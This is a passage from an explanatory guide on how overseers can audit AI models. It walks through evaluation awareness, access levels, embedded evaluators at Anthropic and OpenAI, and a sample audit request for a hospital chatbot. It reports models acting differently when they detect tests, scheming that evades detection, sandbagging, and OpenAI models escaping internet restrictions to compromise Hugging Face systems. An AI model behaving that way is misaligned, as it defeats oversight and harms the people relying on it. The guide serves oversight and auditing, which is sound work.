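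It should then ask how often the model seemed to notice the test, and how the vendor measured this. Suppose the chatbot's reasoning mentions a test in 120 of the 300 clean conversations. If the chatbot behaves better when it notices, those 120 are weak evidence about ordinary use. The other 180 give a limit of 1.7 per cent, instead of 1 per cent for all 300. Even this may be too low, because 120 is a minimum count and the chatbot may have noticed other tests without saying so. A vendor with white-box access can look for this unspoken awareness.

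The most useful question is whether the model's behaviour changed when it noticed it was being tested. Comparing conversations in which it remarked on being tested with those in which it didn't gives some evidence, but the two groups may differ in other ways, since a strange question can both reveal a test and provoke a strange answer. The panel can get better evidence by sending the same 200 patient messages with and without a line saying that they are part of a safety test, and counting how often the advice becomes safer or more dangerous. If the advice is dangerous in 12 of the plain versions and only 2 of the announced ones, the vendor's good scores on obviously artificial tests deserve little weight. Getting the same advice in both versions is only mildly reassuring, because the chatbot may have recognised both as tests. The panel can make that less likely by using real patients' messages,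 with their spelling mistakes and missing details left in.

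## Deciding what access to ask for

More tests can show the hospital board how common a fault might be, but not whether the vendor's training caused it or whether the vendor would notice it once patients were using the chatbot. To find that out, the board or its auditor has to see more than the chatbot's answers. Each further kind of access takes up the vendor's time and exposes some of its secrets, so an overseer should first work out which question it needs the access for.

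### Why answers alone are not enough

A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, which is one of the main reasons Casper and colleagues call black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit. Testers have to guess which inputs matter, and their results depend on those guesses. They also cannot study the parts of a product separately. If the hospital's chatbot refuses to discuss an overdose, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and a patient who phrases the question differently may get past one but not the other. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

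White-box access speeds up the search for failures. A tester at a chat window searches by trial and error. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients, which show how the model's output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. A program can use these gradients to adjust the input step by step towards one that makes the model fail. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, or use interpretability tools to study what it computes.

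Outside-the-box access lets an auditor trace a fault to the data or the decision behind it. If the chatbot underrates heart attacks in women, for example, the training data may contain few such cases. The auditor can also check whether the training data included the test questions, since a model can score well on questions it has already seen. In the list of techniques that Casper and colleagues compiled, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to check data or methods, even with white-box access, but cannot test the model with outside-the-box access alone.

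Casper and colleagues based their case for deeper access on a survey of techniques and did not measure how many more faults auditors find with it. Later experiments support only parts of their case. In AuditBench, the best black-box tools, which needed an API, did better than every tool for inspecting a model's internals. In the sandbagging game, the specialists identified Cedar only after they were allowed to train the models. In Srivastava's proof, much of the white-box evaluator's advantage came from a sample of real use. An overseer with limited bargaining power should therefore ask for an API, data on real use and the right to fine-tune before asking for interpretability work.

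Evaluation awareness is still a reason to look inside a model, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that it makes white-box access necessary for outside evaluators. But it does not follow that today's interpretability tools can supply evidence that behavioural tests cannot.

### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have real reasons to refuse access. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model, and details of its training would help competitors. To address these concerns, researchers have proposed structured access, which gives outsiders defined kinds of access under set conditions without handing over the model.

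Casper and colleagues describe one version, which they call de facto white-box access. The auditor runs programs on the model indirectly and sees the results but cannot copy the weights. They say this allows every test that full white-box access does. They also suggest secure research rooms and legal safeguards like those already used for audits in other industries.

How well such controls work depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit into a few sentences, such as an improvement to an algorithm. A company can protect the first kind by keeping the work on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves them. If the training data fill 10 terabytes and the auditor can take out 10 megabytes a day, copying even a thousandth of the data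 would take 1,000 days. An auditor can simply remember the second kind, so companies rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it. An auditor can reduce the risk by asking for such details only when a conclusion depends on them.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a set of test questions loses its value if the developer sees it. If the hospital board sends 200 test questions through the vendor's API, the vendor could keep them and train the next version on them. The board can ask the vendor not to store its messages, which OpenAI has offered to some outside testers, and can hold back 50 questions for a later check. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise look for safeguards that protect both the evaluators and the company's data when the evaluators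 work remotely.

The burden on companies is a harder objection to answer. Waiting for tests of a finished model can delay its release. Apollo Research expects assessments during training to avoid this delay, since they can run alongside the training. But it doubts that companies would gain much from them commercially, because companies already look for the faults that hurt their products. Outsiders are needed mostly to find faults that the company has less incentive to look for. Apollo Research hopes to carry out such assessments itself, so its optimism about avoiding delays deserves some caution, whereas its doubt about the benefit to companies goes against its own interest.

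Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest standard contracts and a named contact at the company to save time. They also report the objection that on-site evaluators may uncover improprieties and create legal trouble. For an overseer, the chance of uncovering improprieties is a reason to send evaluators. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, so close inspection can be compatible with commercial secrecy. But American statutes back those inspectors, while AI evaluators mostly depend on the company inviting them.

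### A ladder of access

The six levels below run from the least to the most intrusive. An overseer can skip some of them. The hospital board, for example, might need the vendor's documents but not access to the model's internals.

| Access | Question it can help to answer | What a non-expert can check in the auditor's report |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | How does the product answer people like our users? | How many conversations there were, who wrote them, and which version answered |
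| API to the underlying model, with its written reasoning | What can the model do without its filters, and does it remark on being tested? | Which safeguards were off, whether the reasoning was unedited, and how many days the work took |
| Internal documents and data on use | Does the company's evidence support its conclusion? | What each conclusion rests on |
| Model internals, through a secure system | Does the model have abilities or aims that its answers do not reveal? | Whether the same method found a known fault in a similar model |
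| Training records and intermediate versions | Did training reward the behaviour, or did a warning sign appear and then vanish? | Who chose which part of the training to examine |
| Employee-like access | Do the company's safeguards work from day to day? | Which requests the company refused, and what it redacted |

An API can separate the model from the product around it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside testers of biological and computer-security risks have tried models both with and without their safeguards, and several other organisations have read models' reasoning directly. Tests without safeguards show what the model can do, while tests with them show what customers will get. A reader who confuses the two could be alarmed or reassured without good reason. Testers also need enough time. O'Brien writes that evaluators such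 as METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lack both the time and the access for rigorous tests.

Access to internal documents lets a non-expert follow the auditor's argument most closely, because the question is often what the company counted as evidence. Anthropic concluded in a February 2026 risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this conclusion rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. A reader doesn't need training in AI to see the weakness. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all agreed, up to about 17 per cent of their colleagues could have disagreed, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

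Documents can also reveal a difference between what a company believes and what it publishes. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions were consistent with the private estimate, so no test of the model could have exposed the difference.

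Sometimes an auditor reviews a company's experiment instead of repeating it, because repeating it would cost too much. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, and asked outsiders to criticise the method. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A non-expert can read such a list and judge whether the reasons for rejection seem scientific or driven by time pressure.

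Auditors can combine levels of access without working on site. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact private information and could withdraw silently before approving any of that information for publication. Readers therefore can't tell from the list of participants whether another company took part and withdrew.

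Most readers cannot judge a method for examining a model's internals, but they can ask how it was checked. If the auditor's tool found nothing in the hospital's chatbot, the board should ask whether the tool found a fault that someone had deliberately planted in a similar model. If nobody tried this, the clean result is only weak evidence that the chatbot has no faults.

Training records can contain evidence that the finished model no longer shows. Apollo Research divides this level of access into testing checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training), inspecting the data and rewards, and reviewing the decisions developers made when something went wrong. The concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo Research argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses the right moments to scheme and its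 developers can't follow its reasoning. An earlier checkpoint may not yet meet both conditions.

The record of decisions matters because a series of sensible corrections can hide a fault. For example, developers who notice alarming reasoning during training may respond by adding examples of more acceptable reasoning. If they do this often enough, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning regardless of what it goes on to do. A non-expert can check in the auditor's report how often a warning sign appeared, what the developers changed, and whether the changes fixed the cause or only hid the sign.

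Companies can begin at this level without revealing much. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. The auditor could also send instructions for grading the data and receive only scores. This protects the company best, but the auditor has to trust scores that the company produced. Apollo Research admits that the method is immature, because nobody has yet seen a schemer emerge outside experiments and so nobody knows how to test for one correctly, even with perfect access.

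### Testing only the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Its main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

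Apollo Research gives two further reasons. One is evaluation awareness, and the other is that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors the model everywhere it runs.

The argument about timing is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that evaluators inside OpenAI would have prevented the break-in. The best evidence that evaluators with inside access find new problems comes from a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. This is encouraging for so little effort, though it concerns one system at one company.

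On-site access is not enough by itself. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

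These incidents matter more to a regulator than to a hospital. A regulator may have to consider what a model could do before anyone outside the company can use it. The hospital's patients use the chatbot only after its release, so testing the finished product is still the right place for the board to start.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it.

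Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company in September to an arrangement with no fixed end.

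Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, so an overseer who reads that "independent evaluators" examined a Claude model should find out which ones and what access they had. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

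### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agreement has its own scope and terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest team whose size is public. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months, compared with less than one person-month for METR's March pilot at Anthropic. They will examine whether models try to subvert developers' methods for aligning or controlling them. The team will write two public reports, under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI may ask the team to redact confidential information, including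 the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A non-expert reading the reports should look for these refusals, because each one means the evaluators heard something they could not publish.

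METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose its own priorities, but only within that run. It will have access to checkpoints and to records from training, tests and the monitoring system. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a test of the monitors.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study the internals of OpenAI's models. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but an overseer should not count it as an independent audit.

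Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of its limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. They can request more access, and will publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff.

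Transluce controls the text of its report, apart from redactions, but cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The public could therefore read a favourable report while the most worrying findings, about an internal-only model, went unpublished. The unredacted version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with oversight of the company would at least see those findings.

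Several critics say these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

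OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz accepts that the programme may satisfy a separate pledge that companies made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but not that it satisfies Altman's. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Evaluators have an incentive to make their access sound impressive, so this admission is strong evidence for the critics, at least about Transluce's own pilot.

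The new terms are still better than the old ones. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, testers needed its written approval before publishing anything, and everything they learned from unreleased models was classed as confidential. Apollo Research and Transluce can now tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but readers should check how long the delay lasted and whether the model went on sale in the meantime.

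Charnock and colleagues recommend stricter terms, which neither company has announced in full. They want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and access to whatever evaluators request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing. The company would also have to publish which recommendations it will adopt. A non-expert can use this list to compare arrangements without understanding the technical work.

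### What the law requires

So far, the law provides for outside evaluation more clearly than for inside access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers of frontier AI to publish frameworks describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with the law's requirements for those frameworks.

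Neither duty, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, creates a right to employee-like access. The European duty concerns what evaluators find when they test a model, while the Illinois audit concerns whether a company has met its obligations. A company could pass the Illinois audit even if its model had a fault that the company's safety plan never mentioned. An overseer who hears that a company "passed an independent audit" should therefore ask whether the audit tested the model or checked the company's compliance.

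The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI go further than these duties, but they depend on public pledges and private contracts. A regulator who relies on them should know what happens if a company ends them early. A buyer such as the hospital can more simply write the access it needs into the purchase contract.

### A request worked through

Suppose the nurses' tests have left the hospital board with one worry, that the chatbot tells patients what they hope to hear. Nobody can test the worry in that form. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. The board can do the same by turning its worry into a claim that the vendor must support:

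> When a patient plays down a symptom that calls for urgent care, the chatbot tells the patient to wait in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations.

The board then has to decide what would support the claim. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) says developers must be able to show that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has never happened in internal use, and that they would detect the reasoning behind it. The same four kinds of evidence apply when the concern is that a chatbot reassures people too much.

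To gather evidence from use, an auditor needs stored conversations, with patients' consent. Suppose one conversation in 50 involves a patient who plays down an urgent symptom. To find 300 of these, the auditor would have to search about 15,000 conversations, or 75 days' worth at 200 a day. If nurses read all 300 and find no dangerous advice, the rule of three supports the claim, but even one failure would leave it unproven.

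Past conversations may come from an older version, so the auditor also needs API access to the exact version that patients will use, with the same system prompt. The auditor can replay the 300 conversations on that version and add harder ones, in which the patient objects two or three times.

To examine the training, the auditor needs a list of the reward signals the vendor used and a sample of the answers patients rated. If patients' approval shaped the chatbot, a good result today may not hold after the next update. If the vendor built the chatbot on another company's model, the vendor can share only its own records, and the auditor should report that the earlier training remains unexamined.

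To test how well the vendor's monitoring system detects over-reassuring replies, the auditor needs permission to plant 40 of them in the material it checks. If the system flags 30, it misses about a quarter of such replies, so if it correctly flags six real ones in a month, the true number is probably nearer eight. It could be higher, because planted replies may be easier to spot than real ones.

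The board can put all this into a short request:

> The vendor will give an independent auditor 15,000 stored conversations, API access to the current version with its system prompt, a list of the signals rewarded in training, a sample of rated answers, and permission to test the monitoring system. The auditor will have 20 working days. The vendor may redact patients' details and trade secrets, but not findings. The auditor will publish what it asked for, what the vendor refused or redacted, who paid for the audit, and which parts of the claim it could not test.

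The last sentence of the request matters most if the vendor agrees to only part of the request. Suppose the vendor provides the conversations and the API but refuses the training records. The auditor could still report that the present version met the limit in 300 conversations. But the auditor would have to add in the public statement that they do not know whether training rewarded reassurance, and so cannot say whether the next version is likely to meet the limit. The board could then approve only the present version and require a new test before any update reaches patients.
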